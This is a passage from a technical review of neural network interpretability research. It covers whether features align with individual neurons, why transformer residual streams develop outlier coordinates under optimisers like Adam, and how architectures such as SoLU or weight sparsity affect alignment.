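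The neurons of two networks can match much more closely if the networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into another, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks significantly improved the match in both ConvNeXt and vision transformers. They had suspected that residual connections pass the early axes on to later layers, but removing the ReLU after each addition in a ResNet-20, which leaves the residual stream entirely linear, made little difference.

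These results are consistent with *Network Dissection*, in which Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Two networks can each have many channels that align with nameable concepts and still differ in which concepts those are, or in what the remaining channels do.

### Removing single units

A channel can match a concept without having much influence on the network's answer. To measure that influence, researchers remove the channel, usually by setting its activity to zero for every input, and record how much accuracy falls.

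Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen units from networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images were also more robust to removal than the five that did worst. They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, and so more directions, which makes a random removal more likely to hit one that matters. Memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise, which does not single out the native axes, so this part of the study gives little evidence about neurons in particular.

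Their other result bears more directly on neurons. They gave each unit a class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. If selective units did most of the work, removing them should do the most damage. In the digit network selectivity was almost unrelated to damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them, for instance by activation maximisation, may be misleading.

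However, a unit can detect a feature perfectly and still have low class selectivity, because the feature may occur in many classes. Curves do, so a perfect curve detector might have an average activation of 1.2 for the class that activates it most and 1.0 for the rest, a selectivity of only 0.09. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features. Their result is therefore evidence against the idea that networks depend on one unit per class, but not against feature alignment.

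### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With the same number of test images in each class, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

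Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the conv5 units. That figure alone would be weak evidence, because the worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, but the study includes a control with the same flaw. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, rotated back, and again recorded the worst drop. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing native units lowered accuracy on the worst class more than removing random directions did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

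This is the best causal evidence here that the native axes are special, though it has a possible confound. A rotation preserves a layer's total squared activity, but that activity may be spread less evenly across native channels than across random directions. Some of the largest drops could then come from removing a few very active channels. Consistent with this, the size of a unit's weights also predicted how much damage its removal did.

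Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from removing a unit by its effect on the worst-hit class. For this reason they found that more selective units mattered more, while Morcos and colleagues did not. How well a unit matched a Broden concept also predicted this damage, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much each helped to tell a given class from all the others, then tested the removals on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

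| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered accuracy on the ski resort class to 64.0%. On average across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that matched concepts best were those that mattered to many classes, as one would expect of a snow or tree detector. Such units would score low on class selectivity, which helps explain why that measure predicted so little. The experiment does not show that each of the 20 units represents a single feature, since a polysemantic unit can also be essential to a class.

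Training can make networks depend less on single units. Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the conv5 channels at each training step (a form of dropout). Removing a unit afterwards did much less damage to any one class, and far fewer channels matched a concept. Batch normalisation also reduced the class information in single units, which agrees with the results of Morcos and colleagues and with the fall in unique detectors in *Network Dissection*. ReLU privileges the channels in all of these networks, so how closely features line up with channels must depend on more than the architecture.

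### A random rotation is easy to beat

*Network Dissection* can only find concepts on its list, as Bau and colleagues point out. Broden has no label for a curve in one orientation, so InceptionV1's curve detectors could score badly even though they are among the clearest examples of alignment. A direction in the rotated layer could also match a feature that nobody has named. The 80% fall therefore applies only to concepts that have a name and enough labelled images, and we do not know its size across all the features the network uses.

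Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a cosine of typically about 1/√256 = 0.06. A feature spread equally over ten channels has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them. Native axes could therefore easily outperform random ones even if every feature were spread over ten channels. The gradual rotations also don't show whether some other basis would give more detectors than the native one. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable angles, and the number of detectors could fall along a random path but rise along a well-chosen one.

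Researchers who look for directions that match concepts better than single channels do usually find them. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used Broden labels to learn a weighted combination of AlexNet's channels for each concept, then compared it with the best single channel on new images. The combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels in conv5, and for 88.1% at deciding whether an image contains the concept. Many of the exceptions were concepts with few training images. The best single channel for a concept often failed to respond strongly to examples of it, a failure that is not visible in the overall IoU.

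A combination has an advantage in this comparison because it can always put all its weight on one channel, so the number of channels needed is more informative. For marking pixels, performance peaked at about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. But the weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned were often correlated with how well each channel did alone, so single channels are a reasonable place to start looking for a concept even when none of them captures it fully.

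In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for a complete set of perpendicular axes that would be more interpretable than the channels, rather than fitting a separate direction to each concept. They used no labels. They reasoned that an image patch usually contains only a few concepts, since a patch of car is not also sky or plane, so they searched for a rotation after which only a small fraction of the axes exceed their thresholds at any one position. On extended versions of the *Network Dissection* score, the axes they found were more interpretable than the channels in several popular networks.

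*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also reports directions in convolutional networks that are more intuitively meaningful than individual neurons. Its automated measure of interpretability was checked against a large database of human judgements about neurons and, unlike Broden, does not depend on a list of concepts.

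## Special coordinates in the residual stream and the role of the optimiser

A few coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers, although none should have a special role, since one can rotate the stream without changing the model's predictions. Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that some residual coordinates of large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

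The vector's alignment with a coordinate axis needs more explanation than its size, since a very long vector could be a useful way to represent some property. A feature of length L in a random direction changes each of the d coordinates by about L/√d. With 1,280 coordinates that is about L/36, so a feature of length 20 would change each by roughly 0.6, and no coordinate would stand out.

The special coordinates, which appear as outlier columns in a layer's input, also stay the same from one dataset to the next. *QUIK* (2023), which presents a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, builds on earlier evidence of this. Engineers can therefore find the columns once, using a small sample. Dettmers and colleagues instead separated the outlier columns on every run and rounded the rest to 8 bits.

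### Measuring whether the axes are arbitrary

In 2023 Anthropic tried to find out what breaks the symmetry, using a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates. The team first counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or word-pieces) each. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates.

Such a count depends on the threshold, so the team also used kurtosis, which needs none. For one activation vector with coordinates xᵢ and mean μ,

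kurtosis = mean((xᵢ − μ)⁴) / [mean((xᵢ − μ)²)]².

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values because it uses the fourth power of each value's deviation from the mean. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and Anthropic argued that the coordinates of a vector on arbitrary axes should have the same kurtosis.

1. To pick a random direction, one can draw every coordinate independently from one normal distribution and rescale the result to length 1. This works because such a sample looks the same after any rotation.
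2. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature's direction is random relative to them, so its coordinates look like a normal sample.
3. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is again normal.

Suppose that 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. After a random rotation, it is about 3, and the largest coordinate is typically around 4. In the trained model, Anthropic likewise measured a kurtosis far above 3 on the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations.

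A kurtosis above 3 is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but axes that align perfectly with features can still give a kurtosis of 3. This would happen if each coordinate carried one feature of its own and the features' strengths were normally distributed. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because many features are probably sparse.

### Normalisation and rounding as suspects

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Anthropic trained a model with RMSNorm and a single shared gain instead. The model performed equally well, and its activations had, if anything, more extreme values. The outliers therefore do not depend on mean subtraction or separate gains.

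Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, and a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the trained RMSNorm model should have damaged it, but the rotation described earlier did not. Rounding could still matter during training, when the gradients also span many orders of magnitude. To test this, the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream.

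In the first, every layer used the same rotation R. A layer's output passed through R on its way into the stream, and the next layer applied Rᵀ before reading it. In exact arithmetic the two cancel, so only rounding should make the model train differently from the baseline. The model performed as well as the baseline. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but after the layers undid the rotation, their input vectors had about as many extreme values as in the baseline, so the outliers had stayed with the axes on which the layers compute.

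In the second model, every read and write had its own random rotation. If one layer put a large signal on its coordinate 7, the next layer would receive that signal spread over all 1,280 coordinates. This model also performed as well as the baseline, but the outliers almost disappeared even when measured on the layers' own axes, leaving small tails that were clearest in the early layers. Anthropic concluded that a single layer favours its axes only weakly and that large outliers arise when all the layers share the same axes.

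A transformer does not need special coordinates to train well, and rounding is unlikely to cause them. The strongest remaining candidate was the optimiser, Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. Anthropic suspected Adam by elimination, and said that some unidentified mechanism could still be involved.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes a weight matrix W by subtracting a multiple of the gradient G, which lists how the loss changes with each weight:

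W ← W − ηG.

If the architecture treats all directions alike, rotating the network's weights W by R rotates the gradient G in the same way. An SGD step with learning rate η then gives RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG), which is a rotated copy of the original updated weights. Momentum, which adds up recent gradients, preserves this property. If the starting weights also come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, SGD is equally likely to produce a network and any rotated version of it.

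Adam divides each weight's step by that weight's typical gradient size:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. On the first step, with the usual corrections, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient. Take two weights with a gradient of (3, 1). Adam's step has the direction (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again takes a step in the direction (1, 1), but turning that back gives (1.41, 0). The gradient is the same in both cases, and only the axes on which the computer stores it have changed.

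This explains how Adam's updates can depend on the choice of axes, but not why Adam would produce a few very large coordinates. In the example, Adam makes the two steps more equal. The calculation gives a reason to test whether Adam produces large coordinates, which has to be done by experiment.

### Replacing Adam with other optimisers

Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. They consider this conclusive. The contrast is large, but the model is tiny, and Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps. Because SGD does not adapt step sizes at all, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of adapting them from the effect of adapting them along the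 stored axes.

A better control keeps the adaptive steps and changes only the axes. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) did this with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the weights onto axes derived from the gradients, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates back. The outliers shrank considerably in 130-million-parameter models. Rotating the axes had the same effect with AdaFactor, another optimiser that adapts each weight separately. These models used normalisation without learned gains, which removes another possible source of special axes.

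He and colleagues define kurtosis slightly differently. They first compute each coordinate's typical size s over many inputs, then take mean(s⁴)/[mean(s²)]² across coordinates. The value is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and d, the number of coordinates, if only one is nonzero. On randomly oriented axes, it should lie between 1, for activations spread evenly over many directions, and about 3, for activations that all lie along one line. Compared with this range, their results for models with about 125 million parameters show that the optimiser matters but does not explain everything.

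| Transformer block | Adam | Adam with larger ε | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm before each layer | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| With gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Without the usual normalisation layers | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

("Adam" here means AdamW, a common variant, and each value is an average over layers.) A larger ε makes the division less sensitive to each weight's gradient history, so the step is closer to plain gradient descent. It lowered kurtosis in all three architectures. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the peak from over 600 to under 10 but made training significantly slower. With gated attention, SOAP was no better than a larger ε. Only the combination of SOAP and the unnormalised block brought kurtosis into the range expected for arbitrary axes.

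The earlier experiment with SGD also did not show whether slow training caused the difference. He et al. compared SGD with Adam in an image classifier that both optimisers could train equally fast, and SGD again produced smaller outliers.

### Why removing normalisation also helps

The bottom row of that table seems to conflict with Anthropic's conclusion about LayerNorm. Bobby He and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers with weaker residual updates and a separate mechanism that keeps attention stable. The new block matched the standard one on text prediction at 1.2 billion parameters, and its kurtosis peaked at around 20, while the standard block's exceeded 1,000. A version that kept normalisation but dropped all its learned gains had the most extreme outliers of any they tried, even though normalisation without gains treats every direction alike.

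The two findings are compatible if normalisation amplifies a preference for certain axes that comes from elsewhere. Anthropic ruled out LayerNorm as the source of the preferred axes, but did not rule out that it affects the size of the outliers. He et al. also attribute the extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation layers and optimisers that adapt the learning rate for each weight separately.

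They also connect the outliers to how alike different inputs look inside the network. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate, n rows and d columns, scaled so that its entries have a mean square of 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ (XXᵀ)²,

where the sum on the right runs over all entries. The right-hand side measures how similar the inputs' activation vectors are. It is nd² if they are equally long and all perpendicular, and n²d² if they are all identical. In one trained model, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 was also the one where the average correlation between inputs rose above 0.8.

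Similarity between inputs cannot be the whole explanation, however, because rotating X leaves XXᵀ unchanged. On random axes, even identical activation vectors give a kurtosis of only about 3, and the second term, the correlations between coordinates, makes up the rest of the total. When inputs are similar, their activations share one large vector, but something else has to align that vector with an axis. He et al. acknowledge that their argument isn't fully rigorous for this reason, and they found that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimiser adapts each coordinate separately.

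### Outliers without Adam

Muon is an optimiser in growing use. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of it. In theory, Muon should leave the axes arbitrary, because it adjusts step sizes for a whole weight matrix at once. If M is the matrix of averaged gradients, with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, Muon steps in the direction UVᵀ, which keeps the directions in the gradient but gives them all the same strength. Rotating M to RM changes the step to RUVᵀ, so the step rotates with the gradient, as it does with SGD.

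In practice, switching from Adam to Muon alone changed little. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon model still had two sources of axis dependence. Its normalisation layers had a separate gain for each coordinate, and Adam still trained its embeddings, as is usual when Muon trains the other matrices.

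Park and colleagues therefore changed the architecture in two ways. They gave each normalisation layer a single gain, and they put a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream, with another before the output, to spread any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates. With only one change, the excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which they used. With both, it was 0.04, and it stayed near zero in a longer run on a trillion tokens.

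Removing Adam completely did not eliminate the outliers either. A run that used Muon for the embeddings as well still had an excess kurtosis of 361, so Adam alone does not explain the outliers. The SOAP comparison is good evidence that adapting steps along the stored axes can produce special coordinates, but the Muon results suggest that even a few axis-dependent parts elsewhere in the model are enough to produce them. Park and colleagues did not train an Adam model with both architectural changes, so their experiment does not measure how much Muon itself contributes to the final result.

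None of these experiments establishes in detail how a small preference for the axes grows into a huge outlier. A partial answer comes from He and colleagues, who split each training step's effect on kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate. The higher-order terms drive most of the increase, which fits their observation that smaller learning rates produce smaller outliers. This analysis identifies which part of the step is responsible, but it does not predict which coordinates will become special.

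### Features or only unusual statistics

A coordinate can produce high kurtosis without representing anything about the input. Suppose that coordinate 7 is 20 for every token in every text. The kurtosis is high, but the coordinate cannot distinguish one input from another. It may still affect the computation, for example by lengthening the vector, which shrinks the other coordinates when the network normalises the vector. Conversely, a coordinate could carry a clear feature with values of ordinary size and have little effect on kurtosis.

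Some of the largest values do depend on the token. Following earlier work, Park and colleagues distinguish outliers that sit in the same coordinate at nearly all positions from "massive activations", which appear in particular layers and mostly at the start of a text or at delimiters such as punctuation. Massive activations often accompany attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite having little meaning. One proposed explanation is that when an attention head has nothing useful to add, it puts its attention on an unimportant token, because its attention weights must sum to one. On this account, massive activations are a by-product of the network pushing the attention scores of all other tokens far below zero.

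Park and colleagues found no massive activations in the models with almost no outliers, but attention sinks remained. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of sink heads had large values in a few coordinates, and most scores were negative. In the other model, the values were spread over many coordinates, and the scores were more balanced. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so both arrangements can have the same effect. The analysis is preliminary and covers one pair of models, but it suggests that the special coordinates are one way to implement a sink but are not required.

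After training on 100 billion tokens, the Adam model averaged 41.5 on ten benchmarks at full precision, and the model with almost no outliers averaged 41.4. But with simple rounding to 4 bits, the Adam model's perplexity was about 80,000, compared with 19.6 for the other model.

Rotating an Adam model after training repairs most of this damage. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream, the MLP activations and parts of attention without changing the model's output at full precision. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues applied this method to an Adam model, and its 4-bit perplexity fell from above 14,000 to 16.6. The large values therefore do not have to sit in single coordinates for the network to work.

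The outliers are therefore good evidence that training privileges the axes. They are poor evidence that features lie on those axes, because the experiments measured only the size of the coordinates. Testing whether ordinary residual coordinates match linguistic properties requires labelled text.

### Directions that the output layer singles out

The residual stream also contains directions that matter for a reason unrelated to stored axes. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix computes a score for each possible next token i,

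score(i) = uᵢ · h,

where h is the final residual vector, after normalisation, and uᵢ is the token's own direction. Moving h along uᵢ raises that token's score. If one rotates the whole model, these directions rotate with it, so they keep their role on any axes, whereas an outlier coordinate stops being an outlier. They do not form a basis, since a model usually has many more tokens than dimensions.

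*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) argues that transformers do most of their computation away from these directions. The paper is a single-author preprint on small models, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Oskin passed each layer's contribution through the unembedding and measured its angle to the model's final scores. The angle was 75 to 96 degrees for attention layers at every depth. For MLP layers, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55.

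Angles near 90 degrees are easy to overinterpret because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. Oskin points this out and adds a causal test. Rotating the value vectors in attention by 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them by 10 degrees in a random direction. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of mixing it with those of other positions, the two rotations raised the loss by about the same amount.

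Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from many positions, which would blur the predictions if that information already pointed towards particular next tokens. The experiment strongly supports the claim that mixing causes the damage, at least for small turns. At 40 degrees the ratio was only 16, because a large random turn also harms the model. The idea that the network keeps these directions clear in order to prevent blurring is an inference, as Oskin acknowledges.

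*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), also a single-author preprint, studies eighteen much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It contrasts the outlier coordinates, which are fixed, with the direction uᵢ of the token the model is about to predict, which changes from one prediction to the next. Guda first removes the part of the residual vector along uᵢ, then sorts the remaining directions by their variance between prompts into a few with the most (D), a few with the next most (S), and thousands of others.

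To test the role of each part, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within it at every step of text generation. When D was scrambled this way, the output first differed from the original at token 1.17 on average, compared with 22.86 for a random set of 12 directions. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response in 42.3% of outputs, compared with 8.8% for S. For instance, some outputs no longer continued the story in the prompt.

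Guda's term "prediction-proximal" for D and S refers to the order in which the method extracts them. Every direction in them is perpendicular to the predicted token's direction by construction. Since D has the most variance, scrambling it probably moves the activation vector much further than scrambling 12 random directions does, which alone could make the output change sooner. The intervention therefore shows that D matters, but not that it matters because of its relation to the prediction.

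Guda measured how folded the activations are in each part and found a steeper change from part to part after removing the prediction direction. Ranking directions by variance alone recovered about 80% of the change on the simplest prompts, but only 46% on the most varied ones. This supports the view that the output layer shapes the geometry of the stream, though "privileged" here means something different from what it means for coordinates.

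### Choosing the basis before training

If only the output directions are fixed by the task, the network should be able to use almost any axes for its intermediate work. Oskin tested this by drawing a random orthogonal basis B before training and rewarding the model for using it. Let M be the matrix of average products between the coordinates of the normalised residual vector, written in the basis B. The added penalty for each of the first six layers is

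Σᵢ≠ⱼ Mᵢⱼ² / (MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ),

which is zero when the average product of every two different coordinates is zero. Dividing by Mᵢᵢ and Mⱼⱼ prevents the model from cheating by making one coordinate so large that the others hardly count. The set-up also included a penalty that kept the first six layers away from the output directions and the last six close to them, and a fixed rotation of the stream between the two halves.

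Seven of eight training runs produced a usable model. In these, the off-diagonal part of M was 3 to 28 times smaller in the prescribed basis than in other bases, and the difference remained after Oskin removed the five strongest directions. The models performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 0.265, against an average of 0.266 for ordinary models. The score on BLiMP, a grammar test, was 0.796, slightly below the ordinary models' range of 0.800 to 0.808 given in the preprint, although Oskin describes both scores as within the ordinary range. Perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. The comparison leaves out failed runs, including four of the nine ordinary ones.

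A single layer can accept a prescribed basis in this sense without any loss in performance. M's principal directions are always perpendicular axes on which its off-diagonal entries are zero, and rotating the whole stream can align them with B. Getting six layers to use the same axes is harder. SliceGPT found that the principal directions of different blocks did not line up in ordinary models, so Oskin's models had to learn a different arrangement, and they did so with little loss in performance.

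Oskin suggests that researchers could use this freedom to choose a basis for its interpretability. The experiment does not do this, because its penalty only discourages correlations between coordinates. If two independent features have mean zero and equal variance, the coordinates are uncorrelated when each feature has its own axis, and they are still uncorrelated after a 45-degree rotation that mixes the features completely. The models adopted the axes that Oskin chose, but the penalty did not favour putting one feature on each axis.

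## Training networks so that features fall on neurons

In an ordinary network, the activation function acts along the same axes that the computer uses to store a layer's activations. If features line up with those axes, researchers cannot tell from observation alone whether the activation function is responsible. They have to change the network and see whether the alignment also changes.

### Moving the activation function's axes

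An activation function does not have to act on the stored coordinates. If the columns of an orthogonal matrix B are some other set of axes, the function

f(x) = B tanh(Bᵀx)

expresses x on those axes, applies tanh (a smooth function that keeps values between −1 and 1) to each new coordinate, and turns the result back. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes networks with activation functions that act along non-standard axes, and a way to check which axes the activations gather around. The name comes from an analogy with a spotlight that turns in a dusty room and lights up more dust in some directions than in others. The check has four steps.

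1. Choose two of the axes, b₁ and b₂, which together span a plane.
2. Turn a direction s through that plane. If the axes are perpendicular, s(θ) = cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂.
3. At each angle θ, count the share of activation vectors x whose cosine with s(θ) is at least some threshold, such as 0.9. This threshold gives a cone that extends about 26 degrees to each side of s.
4. Repeat for every pair of axes.

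If activation vectors cluster around the axes, the count peaks when s points along an axis and falls between axes. If they cluster halfway between two axes, the count peaks 45 degrees from each axis. If they have no preferred direction, the count stays constant.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and examined the compressed layer. The setup was meant to leave the activation function as the only source of special axes. Bird therefore used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, whose updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored, and drew the starting weights from a distribution with no preferred direction. The networks had no normalisation and no activation function just before the examined layer, since tanh could have shaped the vectors simply by limiting their values.

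Before training, the counts along the activation function's axes were close to zero, as expected by chance: in a layer of 24 neurons, a random vector has less than a one in a billion chance of falling inside a given cone. After training, the counts rose and fell in step with the activation function's axes. In a comparison on one network, sweeps along random axes gave no signal, and sweeps along the stored axes gave only a small peak that did not line up with those axes.

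This experiment moved the activation function's axes, and the activations realigned with them. That is stronger causal evidence than any comparison of native and rotated axes in an ordinary network, because such a comparison can show that the native axes are special but not whether the cause is the activation function, the optimiser or something else that shares those axes.

However, the sweep measures where whole activation vectors point, not where features point. In some planes the count reached around 90% of the test images. The vectors for those images all point in nearly the same direction, so direction does little to distinguish the images. Bird does not know why only some axes attract activations, but suggests that the layer's offsets or an excess of neurons might be the reason.

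The sweep can give a flat count even when features are perfectly aligned with the axes. If ten equally strong features are active at once, each on its own axis, the activation vector has a cosine of at most 0.45 with any direction in the plane spanned by two axes, so it never enters the cone.

Bird also looked for features by sweeping separate classes of images. In a network trained on CIFAR photographs, one of the activation function's axes had strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses. Bird interprets this as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. These examples are hand-picked, and some other axes showed no such pattern. The experiment gives good evidence that activation functions draw activations toward their axes, at least in small autoencoders, but only preliminary evidence that single features align with those axes.

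### Does a network work better on shared axes?

If nonlinear functions make some axes more useful than others, forcing a network away from those axes should make it perform worse. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) with 180 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They added a term to the training objective that either raised or lowered a layer's alignment with the same layer of a reference network. In every layer tested, the networks that maximised alignment were significantly more accurate than those that minimised it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

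The study is a conference abstract, and it gives neither the accuracies nor the size of the gap. It also reports no networks trained without the extra term, so the term could have helped one group, harmed the other, or both. The alignment score depends on what the whole layer represents as well as on its individual neurons, so minimising it may have removed useful information instead of just rotating the axes. A fairer control would train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference layer, which holds the same information on different axes.

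Srivastava and colleagues think the result supports the idea that activation functions such as ReLU make certain axes useful. Testing that explanation would require comparing activation functions, but the abstract reports no such comparison.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found specialised axes in layers whose output does not pass through an activation function. They used the activations of several image models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, then refitted the prediction using only the coordinates with the largest weights. In some vision transformers, a small set of the original coordinates predicted the responses much better than an equally small set of randomly rotated ones. Two transformers with the same architecture could differ in this respect if one was trained on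 labels and the other on image captions or unlabelled images.

Robinson and Bonner's result is consistent with Bird's experiment, which shows that an activation function can produce alignment but does not rule out other causes. Robinson and Bonner mention the Adam optimizer as a leading explanation for their result. Their measure also shows only that useful information is concentrated in a few coordinates, each of which could still mix several features.

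### Softmax linear units

If the activation function influences where features settle, a different function might put more of them on single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this in language models. GELU, the function they replaced, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. Their function, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x ∘ softmax(x),

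where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The softmax values add up to one, so a large value on one neuron reduces the output of the others.

A feature loses more of its strength if it is spread over several neurons than if it lies on one. In a layer of four neurons, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of the input's length. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only 25%.

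Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They examined 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At sizes up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, 33% against 42%, and could easily be due to chance with only 60 neurons from each model.

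Some of these neurons are easy to check because, in the one-layer model, a neuron's effect on next-token scores follows almost directly from its output weights. For example, one neuron is active on base64 text, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raise the scores of fragments typical of such strings and lower those of ordinary English words.

The SoLU models in these comparisons had an extra LayerNorm after the SoLU. Without it, a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller. With it, a SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size.

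The extra LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ∘ exp(x)).

The exponential still favours the largest coordinates within each vector. With inputs of 4 and 1, for example, the first output is about 80 times the second. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that these models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate when present, and when none is present, LayerNorm amplifies the weaker features spread over many neurons. Superposition would then return in the small activations, which are easy to overlook.

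They tested this by comparing activations, including weak ones, before and after LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially with body parts. After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result fits their suspicion. The recovery in performance fits it too, though LayerNorm may also have made the model easier to train, which was their original reason for adding it.

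Because the evaluators looked only at strong activations, the increase from 35% to 60% is little evidence about the weak ones, where the hidden features should be. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that this measure is probably not a good guide for designing monosemantic models. The follow-up paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), examined the full range of activations. The SoLU results are therefore good evidence that an activation function can change what neurons respond to most strongly, but weak evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic.

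### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach limits the connections between units. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each optimiser update, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

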